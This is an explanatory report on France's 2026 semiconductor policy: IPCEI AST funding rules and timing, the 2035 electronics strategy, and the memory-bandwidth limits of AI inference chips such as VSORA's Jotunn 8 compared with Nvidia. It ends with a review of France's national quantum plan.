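An associated partner can be a company of any size or a research organisation. Its aid typically comes under the General Block Exemption Regulation, an EU law that lets governments give certain kinds of aid, within fixed limits, without the Commission examining it first. The partner can't use the special IPCEI limits. An indirect partner collaborates with one of the others and may have no public funding.

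Ireland's threshold for direct participants, as opposed to associated partners, is about €50 million of aid, with some flexibility for projects that need between €40 million and €50 million. If France applies the same threshold, €550 million could support at most eleven direct participants, and fewer if it also funds associated partners. The number could be much smaller if the aid is as concentrated as in the 2023 IPCEI, in which STMicroelectronics and Soitec were due to receive about 63% of the French aid. A similar share this time would leave about €200 million for everyone else, enough for four direct participants at €50 million each.

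The threshold may also affect how much companies ask for. A company whose project has a funding gap of €55 million could apply as a direct participant for the full amount, or trim the project and apply as an associated partner for €45 million. The second option would bring €10 million less aid but avoid the examination in Brussels and the annual reports to the Commission. The 2023 IPCEI also used €50 million as the level above which companies had to accept a clawback clause. If the French state keeps that rule, a company just below the threshold will avoid the clawback as well.

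The lighter route has a clear advantage for small firms. Ireland and Finland require the funding-gap calculation only from direct participants, and Finland also requires only them to provide an assessment of the project's effect on competition. The IGF had recommended lighter funding-gap duties for young companies. A start-up that applies as an associated partner gets much the same relief without any change in the rules, but its aid is capped at a lower amount.

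#### Costs and terms

The ministers announced no rates of aid and referred applicants to the specification on Bpifrance's website. The programme covers the same stages as the earlier IPCEIs, from research to first industrial deployment. Business Finland told its own applicants that routine improvements to an existing line and new versions of existing products do not qualify.

Applicants must also contribute their own money. DETE told Irish companies that they would have to provide most of the funding for a project. It set no fixed ratio, but said that the share of public money requested might be the deciding factor between two equally innovative projects. This is a sensible rule for a small budget, because it gives companies a reason not to ask for the largest amount they can justify. The EU procedure does not oblige France to do the same.

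The form of the aid will show how far the government has followed its auditors' advice. The Cour des comptes wanted repayable advances to become the general rule from 2026, according to Theatrum Belli's *Filière des semi-conducteurs*, a defence website's summary of the audit. The July call was the first large chip call since that recommendation. First industrial deployment is the natural place to start using repayable advances, because companies at that stage are close to having sales from which to repay the state. Grants are easier to defend for early research on AI chips, where many projects will fail.

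#### A stronger emphasis on AI

In May the ministers mentioned AI only as one reason for growing demand. In July they said the effort was meant to strengthen France's place in the AI value chain, particularly through technologies that reduce data centres' energy consumption. Lescure spoke of sovereignty over that chain, and Martin listed AI first among the things that need European chips.

The scope remained broader than AI, however. The ministers also wanted France to manufacture the components that "strategic sectors" depend on, a phrase that could cover almost any chip in a car or a missile. A company making power electronics for factories could still apply, though mentioning data centres would probably have helped its application.

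The press reaction was cool. Clubic's *Sur les semi-conducteurs, la France repart à la chasse aux financements européens* (2026) described the state as trying again after spending €8.7 billion in seven years without always knowing where the money had gone. The Cour des comptes had also criticised the tracking of the money, but the €8.7 billion was planned aid, not all of which public bodies had paid. The headline, which says France is chasing European funding, is also misleading because the money is French.

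### When the money could arrive

The French call came late in the programme's timetable. The participating countries held an online meeting on 25 and 26 March 2026 to start the matchmaking stage, when companies look for partners in other countries. Germany had just named its 38 projects. France, one of the three coordinators, opened its call almost four months later, and only the applicants it preselects can join the matchmaking.

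This may have put French companies at a disadvantage. A German firm that started looking for partners in the spring could have settled on Dutch or Irish ones before its French counterparts had applied. Large companies such as STMicroelectronics regularly work with the others and don't need an official introduction. A start-up with few foreign contacts has more to lose from applying late.

After matchmaking, the companies write full proposals and the governments describe the whole programme in a "chapeau" document. The governments then notify the Commission. In its call, Ireland hoped for notification in the second half of 2026 and for projects to begin at the end of the year or in early 2027. Vinnova also hoped for a start in early 2027. Both said this depended on the Commission's approval.

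The 2023 IPCEI suggests a slower pace. The Commission took 16 months to approve it, and the first French payments followed in early 2024. If the governments sent the IPCEI AST projects to the Commission in December 2026 and each step took as long as it did then, approval would come in the spring of 2028 and the first French payments around the end of that year.

That would be after the 18 to 24 months that Macron called decisive in May 2026, which end in May 2028 at the latest. The procedure could go faster this time because the governments have agreed on standard application forms, and many of the officials and companies have been through it before. But a start in early 2027 would require the Commission to examine dozens of projects in a few months, and it needed more than a year for the last 68.

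A company that starts work in the meantime risks losing part of its aid, as happened in the 2018 IPCEI. Waiting is safer, but in a fast-moving field such as AI chips, a company that waits two years could end up designing for a market that has since changed.

### The electronics strategy to 2035

The government had described participation in IPCEI AST as a major part of its new electronics strategy. Macron had promised the strategy for July, but the government presented it on 1 December, three months after the call for projects closed. Companies therefore had to submit their projects before seeing the national priorities those projects were meant to serve.

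According to Le Monde Informatique's *Stratégie électronique* (2026), the strategy aims to consolidate France's place in the world chip industry, with particular emphasis on AI components and securing supplies. Lausson described it as a bet on FD-SOI and on chips for AI that uses less energy.

The strategy's budget is the €550 million pledged in May, compared with more than €5 billion for the 2022 strategy. More than half of the earlier sum was for the Crolles factory, so the drop in support for everything else is smaller than it looks. But the new strategy runs until 2035, and €550 million spread evenly over nine years would be about €60 million a year. The government will need more money if it wants the strategy to last that long, and under the present plan that money would have to come from what is left of France 2030. Later funding depends on the successor plan, and so on the next president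 and parliament.

The bet on FD-SOI builds on a French strength, and chips that use little power are attractive to anyone with a large electricity bill. But the main French project for making more of them is the expansion at Crolles, where GlobalFoundries had yet to invest by November 2025. If the American company stays away, France could pay to develop new FD-SOI chips and have less capacity than planned to manufacture them. This problem predates the strategy, and the IPCEI money can't solve it because that funding stops at first industrial deployment.

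#### Could anyone tell whether it worked?

Each numerical target that the Cour des comptes had asked for would name a type of chip, a quantity and a date. The government might decide, for example, that by 2030 French carmakers should be able to buy half their power chips from factories in Europe. Officials could check progress towards that target every year and choose the applicants whose projects would do most to meet it.

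Consolidating France's place in the world industry is not a target of that kind, because a government could claim success if French companies' sales rose, if their market share held steady, or even if both fell but one company became a world leader in a small field. Securing supplies is a more useful aim, but only once someone has specified which supplies, for whom, and against what sort of interruption. The emphasis on AI makes this harder to specify, because "components for AI" can mean an accelerator, an optical link between servers or a chip that regulates a data centre's power supply, and France's position is very different in each.

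#### Dependence on Nvidia

On the day of the presentation, Macron told Politico that Europe was "very, very" dependent on Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI accelerators. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron veut diversifier les fournisseurs de semi-conducteurs en Europe* (2026) reported his remarks. Macron said that anyone who builds a data centre today needs Nvidia, although other companies supply comparable equipment and Europe is beginning to diversify. He wanted to go further to "derisk" the European model.

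Diversifying is a more modest aim than sovereignty, and more realistic for the next few years. A data centre operator that buys from another American company as well as Nvidia is less exposed to one supplier's prices and delays, but the American government could still restrict exports. Only a supplier outside American control could protect it against that. The IPCEI might eventually produce one, but on the timetable above, companies would still be waiting for their first payments well into 2028.

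Designing chips in Europe would not remove every foreign dependence either. Lausson pointed out that a processor at the centre of the French plans is still made in Taiwan.

### Chips Act 2

On 3 June 2026, twelve days after Macron's speech, the European Commission proposed a new semiconductor law to replace the 2023 Chips Act. The French government sent the text to both houses of the French parliament on 16 July, the day it opened the call for projects. The European Parliament and the member states can both amend the Commission's *Proposition de règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2026), and must agree on a final text before it becomes law. The 2023 Act applies until the new law takes effect.

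The proposal changes nothing immediately for a company that applied to the French call, and is more likely to affect it later. The EU treaty itself permits IPCEI aid, so France can fund its part of IPCEI AST whether or not Chips Act 2 passes. That aid can take a company as far as a first production line. If the company then wants to build a large factory, as STMicroelectronics did at Crolles, it will need a different permission, which today comes through the Chips Act framework that the new law would replace. The outcome also matters to companies that use FAMES or another pilot line, because the 2023 law supports those lines.

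In May the French government also promised to promote the use of European chips, including through public purchasing, and to take "ambitious positions" in the negotiations over the new law. This support for demand could matter more to some applicants than another grant, since a subsidised product still needs buyers.

Public purchasing is an imprecise way to support European chips, though, because governments buy few chips directly. They buy computers, vehicles, telephones and weapons, and the manufacturers choose the chips. To favour European chips, a ministry would have to set conditions for components deep in its supplier's supply chain, then check that they were met. That is feasible for a supercomputer with a few types of processor, but much harder for a car with hundreds or thousands of chips. Buyers would also pay more whenever the European chip was more expensive or less efficient,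 and subsidy figures would not include that cost.

Some commentators doubted that the law could do what its supporters hoped. FW.MEDIA's *L'Europe peut-elle devenir la troisième puissance mondiale des semi-conducteurs ?* (2026), an article in the French technology press, argued that Europe has leading companies but does not control the production chain. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and STMicroelectronics, Infineon, NXP and Soitec are strong in cars, power electronics and materials. But the most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, the best memory from South Korea, and most of the design software from the United States.

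This is a good description of the problem, and it helps explain why the governments behind IPCEI AST gave up on leading everywhere. It also supports their idea of making Europe indispensable. If Taiwan can't make advanced chips without ASML's machines, Europe has bargaining power even though it makes few such chips itself. But that power helps only if governments are prepared to use it, and withholding the machines would also hurt European chip buyers.

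### The €525 million design platform

In November 2026 the EU launched a €525 million platform to help companies design chips. Golberg (2026) reports in *L'UE débloque 525 millions d'euros pour faire émerger des champions européens* that advanced start-ups can win grants of up to €16 million. The platform falls under the 2023 Chips Act, so it does not have to wait for the new law. European companies earn less than 1% of the world's chip design revenue, according to Euronews' *Europe is betting €525 million on chip design start-ups* (2026).

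The platform's budget is nearly the same size as France's €550 million, but it is only for design and for start-ups across the EU, while the French money is for French projects in seven technology fields, including manufacturing. If the EU spent the platform's whole budget on maximum-size grants, it could support 32 companies.

A French start-up that designs chips but has no factory may do better to apply to the platform. A grant of €16 million is well below the €50 million that Ireland expects a direct participant in the IPCEI to need. The start-up would also not have to fit its work into a programme of dozens of companies and wait for the Commission to approve the whole programme. STMicroelectronics and Soitec have more to gain from the IPCEI because they need to install equipment and prove new manufacturing processes.

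A start-up could also use both in turn, first an EU grant to design a chip and later IPCEI aid to bring it into production. The governments behind IPCEI AST intended something like this when they asked for the programme to build on the design platform and the pilot lines. The start-up could not charge the same expense to both, and any public money it had already received for a project would reduce the funding gap that France was allowed to fill.

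Whether the grants are large enough depends on the chip. For a specialised sensor or a simple processor, €16 million could pay for much of the design work. An advanced AI accelerator can cost several times that before the foundry delivers the first unit, and the company still has to write software good enough for customers to switch from Nvidia. Such a company would also need private investors, and the grant would mainly help it get far enough to attract them.

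## The AI chips the programme is meant to produce

The governments behind IPCEI AST are not trying to build a European copy of Nvidia's best-known chips, which are GPUs (graphics processing units). GPUs do thousands of calculations at once. Engineers developed them to draw images, and AI companies adopted them later. In the list of technology fields that RVO published, the governments wrote that the goal is "not to compete with standard GPU architectures at small technology nodes". A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a length in nanometres. With a smaller node, a company can fit more transistors on a chip and run each one on less energy.

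AI chips are one of seven fields:

| Field | What projects may cover |
|---|---|
| AI chips and accelerators | Specialised processors, memory chips, computing inside memory, neuromorphic chips |
| Chiplets and advanced packaging | Combining several chips in one package, using European experience with nodes of 22 nanometres and above |
| Sensors for autonomy | Image, radar, lidar, chemical, biological and quantum sensors |
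| Photonic integrated circuits | Optical links between chips, transceivers, optical processors |
| Power electronics | Silicon carbide and gallium nitride chips, including production on 300 mm wafers |
| Secure communication | 6G, quantum-safe and free-space optical communication |
| Enabling technologies | Design software, materials, manufacturing and test equipment |

The AI field covers a broad range of chips. Neuromorphic chips, for example, imitate nerve cells, which fire only when they have a signal to pass on. Chips in this field may be for data centres or for "edge" devices, such as cars, cameras and factory robots that run AI themselves. The governments also want to promote RISC-V, an open set of basic processor commands that any company can build on without paying for a licence.

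The exclusion rules out a standard GPU on a small node, but VSORA's Jotunn 8 would seem to fit because it is a specialised accelerator with a different architecture, even on the same node. VSORA would have more difficulty with the type of spending, because IPCEI aid covers research and first industrial deployment, and a designer whose chips are made in Taiwan has little industrial deployment in Europe for France to subsidise.

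Lausson (2026), in *Stratégie puces 2035*, similarly described the French electronics strategy as choosing where to compete instead of trying to make everything. Leaving standard GPUs to Nvidia makes sense only if other designs can do something that GPUs do badly. Running language models is the best candidate, because a GPU often spends much of that time waiting for data.

### Why memory limits a language model

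A language model consists largely of weights, billions of numbers that its developers adjust during training. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor multiplies and adds using nearly every weight. It has no room to store them all, so it fetches them from separate memory chips, uses each one once, and fetches them again for the next token.

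Take a model whose weights fill 70 gigabytes, or 70 billion weights of one byte each, on a chip that reads 7 terabytes per second:

- Time to read the weights: 70 GB ÷ 7,000 GB/s = 0.01 seconds
- Fastest possible output for one user: 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 tokens per second

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs a multiplication and an addition, so 100 tokens per second require 14 trillion operations per second. A chip capable of 2,000 trillion operations per second, a realistic figure for a current accelerator, would use less than 1% of its capacity, so doubling that capacity wouldn't produce tokens any faster.

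Developers can raise the limit by storing each weight in fewer bits. Using four bits instead of eight shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes and doubles the limit to 200 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models can also run faster than a limit calculated from their full size, because they use only some of their weights for each token.

Fetching data takes energy as well as time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) reports that reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for a calculation on the processor. Those figures are for an older generation of chips, but newer ones would have to be very different to change the conclusion.

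The imbalance has also been growing. The arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed at which they read memory rose only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), by Google engineers Ma and Patterson.

When a processor handles a long prompt, arithmetic rather than memory usually limits its speed, because it can work on all the prompt's tokens together and reuse each weight thousands of times. The same is true of training. GPUs suit both jobs well, which is one reason Patel and Singh still consider them the main chips for training.

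### Serving many users at once

Operators rarely run a model for one person at a time. Once the processor has fetched a weight, it can use it for the next token of every waiting user. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for the number of users at which reading and calculating take equally long:

Users = (bytes per weight × operations per second) ÷ (2 × bytes read per second)

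With the numbers above, that is (1 × 2,000 trillion) ÷ (2 × 7 trillion), or about 143 users.

| Users served together | Tokens per second for each user | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 143 | 100 | 14,300 |
| 286 | 50 | 14,300 |

Up to 143 users, each additional one costs almost nothing. Beyond that the chip has no spare arithmetic, and everyone's answers slow down.

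This is still too optimistic because it leaves out the key-value cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in a conversation. Each user has a separate cache, which the processor must read again for every new token. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000.

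With 143 users at 4,000 tokens each, the caches add 186 gigabytes to the 70 gigabytes of weights. Reading all 256 gigabytes takes about 37 milliseconds, so each user gets 27 tokens per second and the total for all users falls from 14,300 tokens per second to about 3,900. A single user with a 128,000-token conversation would get at most 62 tokens per second instead of 100.

The case for "other architectures" is therefore strongest for long conversations and for users who need fast answers. An operator with many short requests still needs to do a lot of arithmetic, and the smallest transistors help with that.

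Memory makers are also making the memory itself faster. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. At a 2026 conference, Samsung demonstrated a stack that reads 3.3 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Eight such stacks would raise the single-user limit in the example to about 375 tokens per second. Samsung and its main rival in HBM, SK Hynix, are both South Korean, so Europe would have to buy this memory from abroad.

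### Computing inside or beside memory

Another remedy is to shorten the distance the data travels. Processing-in-memory puts small processors on the memory chip itself. Processing-near-memory keeps the processor on a separate chip but places it very close to the memory, often directly above or below it.

Ma and Patterson estimate that computing in memory provides 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, and computing near memory 2 to 5 times. They still prefer computing near memory for data centres because it is easier to program. Each processor inside a memory chip can reach only 32 to 64 megabytes, so software would have to split the 70-gigabyte model into more than a thousand pieces that rarely need to communicate. With computing near memory, each piece can be 16 to 32 gigabytes, so three to five would be enough.

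Patel and Singh are more enthusiastic about processing-in-memory, calling it the most promising near-term response to the memory problem. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since Ma and Patterson complain that some researchers use the term for both designs. Ma and Patterson's objection about software is harder to dismiss because it comes from experience with large models.

A European designer who wants to add processors to standard memory chips also needs a memory manufacturer to cooperate, and a large manufacturer may prefer its own design. Two of Ma and Patterson's three examples of computing in memory are from Samsung and SK Hynix, both large memory manufacturers, and the third is from UPMEM, a company founded in Grenoble.

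European companies have a better chance with small models that run on devices. Ma and Patterson think processing-in-memory could work in mobile devices, where models are smaller and there is only one user. A camera or car sensor could keep a small model in memory built into the processor, so it wouldn't have to fetch the model from another chip. Researchers at FAMES, the pilot line in Grenoble, are developing this kind of built-in memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.

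### FD-SOI, Soitec and STMicroelectronics

In an ordinary transistor, some current leaks into the silicon underneath. FD-SOI transistors have a thin layer of insulation there, which reduces the leak. Designers can also apply a voltage from below to make a transistor faster when there is work to do or reduce its power use when there isn't.

This is useful in a battery-powered device that spends most of the day waiting for an event. It helps much less with a large language model serving one user. By Patel and Singh's figures, each 64-bit read brings in eight one-byte weights, enough for 16 operations. Those operations use 3 picojoules each, or about 50 in total, which is less than 4% of the energy of even the lowest-energy read. A transistor that halved the energy of arithmetic would therefore save only about 2% of the total energy.

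When 143 users share each read of the weights, arithmetic uses more energy than the read, so efficient transistors become valuable. But in that market FD-SOI has to compete with TSMC's smallest transistors. The CEA seems to accept this in its press file on FAMES, which says Europe is concentrating on energy efficiency and embedded electronics instead of competing directly on the most advanced transistors.

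FAMES opened its new cleanroom in January 2026. By then, researchers had validated results in advanced FD-SOI, radio components, built-in memory, 3D stacking and power management, according to Chip Scale Review's *FAMES pilot line inauguration* report (2026). They used 300 mm wafers, the size that large factories use, which makes the results easier to transfer. These are still research results, not sales or performance figures for a finished AI chip. CEA's *FAMES pilot line inauguration* (2026) puts the investment at €830 million. France 2030 and the European Commission jointly fund the French part, which at €730 million exceeds France's entire €550 million budget for IPCEI AST.

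Soitec makes the wafers for FD-SOI near Grenoble. It bonds two silicon wafers with insulation between them, then splits off all but a thin film of one. Euronews' *Soitec* (2026) describes the company's products as being used worldwide, from smartphones to data centres. The steps before and after Soitec's often take place outside Europe. Japanese companies are the largest suppliers of the plain silicon wafers that firms like Soitec start with, and many of the foundries that turn specialised wafers into chips are in Asia or the United States.

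STMicroelectronics covers more of the chain, since it designs FD-SOI chips and manufactures them at Crolles. But much of its assembly and testing takes place in Asia, so a chip can leave France on a finished wafer and return as a packaged component.

### Optical links

A company can also speed up a model by dividing it among several chips that read in parallel. Eight of the chips from the example would read the weights in 1.25 milliseconds, which would raise the limit to 800 tokens per second.

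But the chips have to exchange results as they work. If the model has 80 layers and each layer requires two exchanges of 5 microseconds each, the exchanges add 0.8 milliseconds per token and cut the output to about 490 tokens per second. *LIMINAL* (2025), a mathematical model of these limits, therefore treats the delay between chips as a separate constraint, alongside memory speed and size.

Electrical signals in copper weaken quickly at high data rates, so the chips must be close together or use more energy to communicate. Light in an optical fibre travels much farther with little loss. A photonic integrated circuit puts the components that send, steer and detect light on a chip that engineers can place in the same package as a processor.

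Optical links mainly save energy and let more chips connect directly. They don't remove the delay in sending data between chips, because converting signals to light and back also takes time. A direct optical connection shortens the delay if it replaces a route through several switches. Ma and Patterson argue that running a language model often involves frequent small messages, for which a short delay matters more than the amount of data a link can carry.

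Patel and Singh expect photonics to be useful for data links sooner than for computation, and think optical processors are not ready for the largest models. Their view favours the more modest projects in the IPCEI's photonics field. The governments say Europe has a strong pioneering position in photonics, but admit that it lacks common standards and depends on vulnerable overseas supply chains.

A European supplier's best customer might well be Nvidia, which, like the American chip company Broadcom, is developing optical connections for its own systems. Such sales would not reduce European data centres' dependence on Nvidia, though the company could come to rely more on European suppliers.

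### Packaging and the Tessalia plant

Packaging used to consist mostly of putting a chip in a protective case and attaching its contacts. In an AI accelerator, it also determines how quickly the processor can reach its memory. TSMC's CoWoS process places processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with thousands of tiny wires that connect them.

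Packaging also lets a designer split one large chip into smaller pieces, called chiplets, and use an expensive advanced node only where it helps. The IPCEI governments hope this will reduce Europe's reliance on the smallest nodes. That hope is reasonable for interposers and for chiplets that handle connections or power, because these work well on older nodes. Chiplets that do the arithmetic would still benefit from a small node, so good packaging reduces the number of advanced chips Europe must import but does not eliminate the need for them.

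Europe does almost none of this work today, according to Großwald's *Foxconn, Radiall and Thales Break Ground on the Tessalia Semiconductor Plant* (2026). Journal du Net's *Avec le projet Tessalia, Thalès peut-il combler l'angle mort de l'industrie* (2026) calls this gap the European chip industry's blind spot.

On 1 June 2026, ten days after Macron's speech, the French companies Thales (defence and electronics) and Radiall (connectors) and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn laid the foundation stone of a packaging plant at Le Barp, near Bordeaux. Their joint venture, Tessalia, expects to start production at the end of 2029 and to make more than 50 million components a year by 2033, with 800 employees at full production. Thales (2026) said the investment "could exceed" €250 million by 2033 and that the partners hoped other industrial companies would join. The release does not give the amount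 the partners have already committed.

Tessalia seems unlikely to relieve the shortage of packaging for AI chips. Its main markets are aerospace, telecoms, cars and medical devices. I-Connect007's *Foxconn, Thales Group Announce Strategic Partnership in Semiconductor and Space*, published when the project was first announced, describes fan-out wafer-level packaging, which spreads a chip's contacts over an area larger than the chip. This method is better suited to compact components than to a large accelerator with eight stacks of HBM. The plant should bring assembly and testing to France, but it will license the technology from Foxconn, and the chips it packages may come from anywhere.

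STMicroelectronics is preparing its own $60 million pilot line for chip packaging in Tours. It plans to package chips on large rectangular panels, which hold more chips than round wafers. It expected the line to start operating in the third quarter of 2026 and intends it for radio, analogue, power and digital products. As with Tessalia, AI accelerators are not the obvious first use.

### Power chips for data centres

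A data centre receives electricity at high voltage, but a processor needs about one volt. Each conversion in between wastes some power as heat. Chips made of silicon carbide or gallium nitride can switch faster than ordinary silicon ones and waste less power, and STMicroelectronics already produces both.

Suppose the processors in a data centre need 100 megawatts and the converters waste 10% of the incoming power. The centre must draw 111 megawatts. If better chips cut the waste to 7%, it would draw about 107.5 megawatts, roughly 3% less. Though small for one building, that saving would be large across the industry. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will roughly double from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030.

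This route best fits the French government's stated aim of reducing data centres' energy consumption. STMicroelectronics could sell the chips for any data centre, whoever supplied the accelerators, and customers wouldn't have to rewrite their software. But this approach wouldn't change Nvidia's position. The IPCEI also requires new work to differ clearly from work in the 2023 programme, so companies can't ask for more money just to continue their old projects.

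### VSORA's Jotunn 8

VSORA is the clearest French attempt to offer an alternative to Nvidia. It began in 2015 and moved from vehicle chips to data-centre chips. Peddie's *Vsora shifts from vehicles to data center AI inferencing* estimated its total funding at about $65.7 million, including a €40 million round that an EU fund joined. Evertiq's *Ardian Semiconductor invests in French fabless firm VSORA* (2026) reported that Ardian Semiconductor put in more money in August 2026 to speed up VSORA's entry into the market.

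The Jotunn 8 is designed for inference, which means running models that are already trained. In a release on Design & Reuse, VSORA said the chip performs 3,200 trillion operations per second at more than 50% utilisation and uses half the power of conventional chips. These figures are design targets, because VSORA published them before it had any finished chips from TSMC. VSORA also expected full volume production in the first quarter of 2026, but the first units did not arrive until May.

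Competitors already have measured results:

| Chip or system | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| VSORA Jotunn 8 | 3,200 trillion operations per second; half the power of conventional chips | Company's design targets |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPX | 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, with 100,000 tokens of context | Artificial Analysis benchmark |
| Taalas HC1 | Almost 17,000 tokens per second per user on Llama 3.1 8B | Company's figure |

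Nvidia sells the Groq system alongside its GPUs. Groq's original design kept a model's weights in fast memory on the processors, so Nvidia now also competes in "other architectures". The Canadian-founded start-up Taalas goes further and builds a single model permanently into the chip, as heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* explains. The chip runs that model very fast but cannot run any other. OpenAI has tested its own inference chip, Jalapeño, on a public benchmark. The systems in the table ran models of different sizes, so their speeds cannot be compared directly.

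The memory example gives a rough check on VSORA's claims. DataCentreNews UK reports that the Jotunn 8 has 288 gigabytes of HBM3E, the same type of memory Nvidia uses in its Blackwell GPUs. If that means eight stacks, the chip can read at most about 10 terabytes per second, based on the figures in Ma and Patterson. That would limit it to about 140 tokens per second for one user of the 70-gigabyte model. A Blackwell GPU with eight stacks has the same theoretical limit, and Nvidia's newer Rubin generation uses the faster HBM4.

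VSORA's advantage would have to come from how well its chip uses its arithmetic capacity. At one byte per weight, the chip would need at least 80 users sharing each read of the weights to keep half of that capacity busy while generating text, and more once the users' key-value caches took up some of the bandwidth. The company has added a large, very fast memory on the processor. According to SemiWiki, a chip industry site, it works like an enormous set of registers, the storage from which a processor takes numbers for its calculations. This memory could help with long prompts and large groups of users, but it can't hold a 70-gigabyte model, so those weights still have to come from HBM.

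Most of the physical work on the chip takes place in Asia. DIGITIMES's *GUC showcases VSORA Jotunn8 AI processor at TSMC Europe Symposium* says that Global Unichip Corp. (GUC), a Taiwanese company, managed everything from netlist to manufacturing. GUC turned the netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them, into a physical layout, added the connections to the HBM and prepared the package. TSMC makes the chip on its 5-nanometre node and packages it with CoWoS. France contributes the architecture, the logic design and the software.

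### Would such chips reduce dependence on Nvidia?

Boursorama's *Data centers* (2026) quotes Macron as saying on 1 December 2026 that equipment comparable to Nvidia's is already available. If so, customers who still buy Nvidia's have some other reason, and Europe's main need may not be another chip. Patel and Singh cite a projection that Nvidia will hold 70–75% of the accelerator market through the decade, despite growing competition from Google, Amazon and several start-ups.

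Software is a large part of what makes switching from Nvidia's chips difficult, because programmers have spent years writing and tuning code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. According to SemiWiki, VSORA tries to avoid this problem by letting developers keep using PyTorch and ONNX, common tools for building and exchanging models, without writing low-level code. This could make switching fairly easy for a standard model. But a company that has tuned its own code for Nvidia's GPUs would have to redo some of that work, and VSORA would have to keep adding support for new kinds of model.

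Patel and Singh find that specialised chips do best with large, stable workloads. A public agency that ran the same model for millions of requests could test the Jotunn 8 once and use it for years, while a research laboratory that changes its models every month would have more reason to stay with GPUs. The Jotunn 8 is only for inference, so a European company would still need other chips to train its models.

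Manufacturing changes less than the nationality of the designer suggests:

| Step | Nvidia GPU | VSORA Jotunn 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and software | Nvidia, United States | VSORA, France |
| Physical design | Nvidia | GUC, Taiwan |
| Making the processor | TSMC | TSMC |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | A few suppliers, mostly South Korean | The same small group |

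A European data centre that bought the Jotunn 8 would have some protection if Nvidia raised its prices or gave other customers priority, but none if a war or blockade stopped exports from Taiwan. VSORA also has to compete with Nvidia for TSMC's packaging capacity, and a start-up has little bargaining power against one of the foundry's largest customers.

French-designed chips would give Europe only partial protection against American export controls. If Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's GPUs to Europe, the restrictions might not cover a French design. But TSMC relies on American equipment and software, and in 2020 the American government used that reliance to stop it making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Washington could try the same with a European customer.

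Macron did not present Nvidia as an immediate threat, and Journal du Net reported that he saw no security risk for France. A French inference chip that sold in significant numbers would help with the diversification he wants, even if TSMC made it, but sovereignty would require much more.

To make a chip like the Jotunn 8 entirely in Europe, a company would need a foundry with a comparable node, a plant that can package large processors with HBM, and a supplier of HBM. The nearest Europe has to such a foundry is Intel's factory in Ireland, which is American-owned. IPCEI aid could help with the packaging, but neither Tessalia nor the pilot line in Tours is aimed at large accelerators. The AI field does include memory chips, but developing HBM would mean catching up with companies that have been making it for more than a decade.

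## France's quantum plan from 2021 to December 2026

France had strong laboratories when it entered the race to build a reliable quantum computer, and nobody has yet built one, whereas in chips it is trying to catch up with companies that have been selling products for decades. Macron launched a national quantum strategy in January 2021, nine months before he announced France 2030, which now pays for much of the strategy.

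### The 2021 strategy

Under the strategy, the state wanted to develop quantum computers, quantum sensors, quantum communications and the "enabling technologies" that all three need, such as lasers and very cold refrigerators. The fifth aim was post-quantum cryptography, meaning new codes that run on ordinary computers and that a quantum computer should not be able to break.

In a March 2024 progress review, the French government put the whole effort at €1.8 billion over four years. Public investment made up €1.065 billion of this, which leaves about €735 million from other sources. Later accounts often overlook the distinction between public and other funding. Clubic's *La Cour des comptes fait le grand bilan du quantique en France* (2026), for example, introduces the €1.8 billion as public support.

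The state also had less freedom over the public part than the total suggests. The Paris think tank Institut Montaigne reviewed the first plan while preparing recommendations for the second. Its paper *Quantique* criticised the sources of funding as too rigid for a market that was still taking shape. The think tank found that the authorities had real flexibility over only €650 million. The remaining €415 million or so was presumably money that research bodies already had, or could spend only in fixed ways.

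The government did not say in its 2024 review or its May 2026 release how much of the first plan's money it had paid out.

### What the first plan achieved

In May 2026 the French government called the results "remarkable". It counted 40% more master's degrees and 25% more doctorates in quantum subjects, 67 European research projects, ten grants from the European Research Council and more than 600 publications. It also named seven of the "more than ten" French companies it considers internationally recognised, and listed three quantum computers at the TGCC, although it did not sign the contract for the third until the following month.

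Most of these figures measure activity, and the government gave no starting point for the degrees. Its March 2024 claims were easier to check. It said then that France had reached 350 "useful" qubits and would have 2,000 within two years. The May 2026 release, published after that deadline, includes neither number, and the largest machine it describes, Ruby, has 100 qubits. But the government had not defined "useful", so it is hard to be certain that France missed the target.

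The government also said French start-ups and small firms had 20% of the world market. There were so few buyers in 2024 that a handful of orders could have changed that share by several points.

The Cour des comptes, which worked in parallel with its German counterpart, published an outside evaluation in July 2026, two months after Macron's pledge. The auditors found that the state had managed the money well and that the successes were real but fragile, according to the July edition of The Quantum Insider's *French National Quantum Update* (2026). They warned that the strategy no longer matched the pace of international competition. Clubic reports that government departments disagreed about who should direct the money, and that the Cour made six recommendations.

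This verdict is more favorable than the one the same auditors gave on chips three months earlier, when they found that nobody in the state had a complete list of the aid. DG Trésor, the French Treasury, also sees strengths: world-class laboratories, several leading start-ups and one of Europe's highest numbers of quantum patents relative to GDP.

None of these findings shows how much would have happened without the strategy. In an October 2026 audit of the whole of France 2030, the Cour concluded that nearly half of the projects would have gone ahead without public aid, as reported in Journal du Net's *La Cour des comptes pointe l'efficacité limitée du plan France 2030* (2026). Quantum start-ups may need state aid more than the average recipient does, because they are years away from making a profit. But private investors have also been willing to fund them, so some of their projects might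 also have gone ahead without it.

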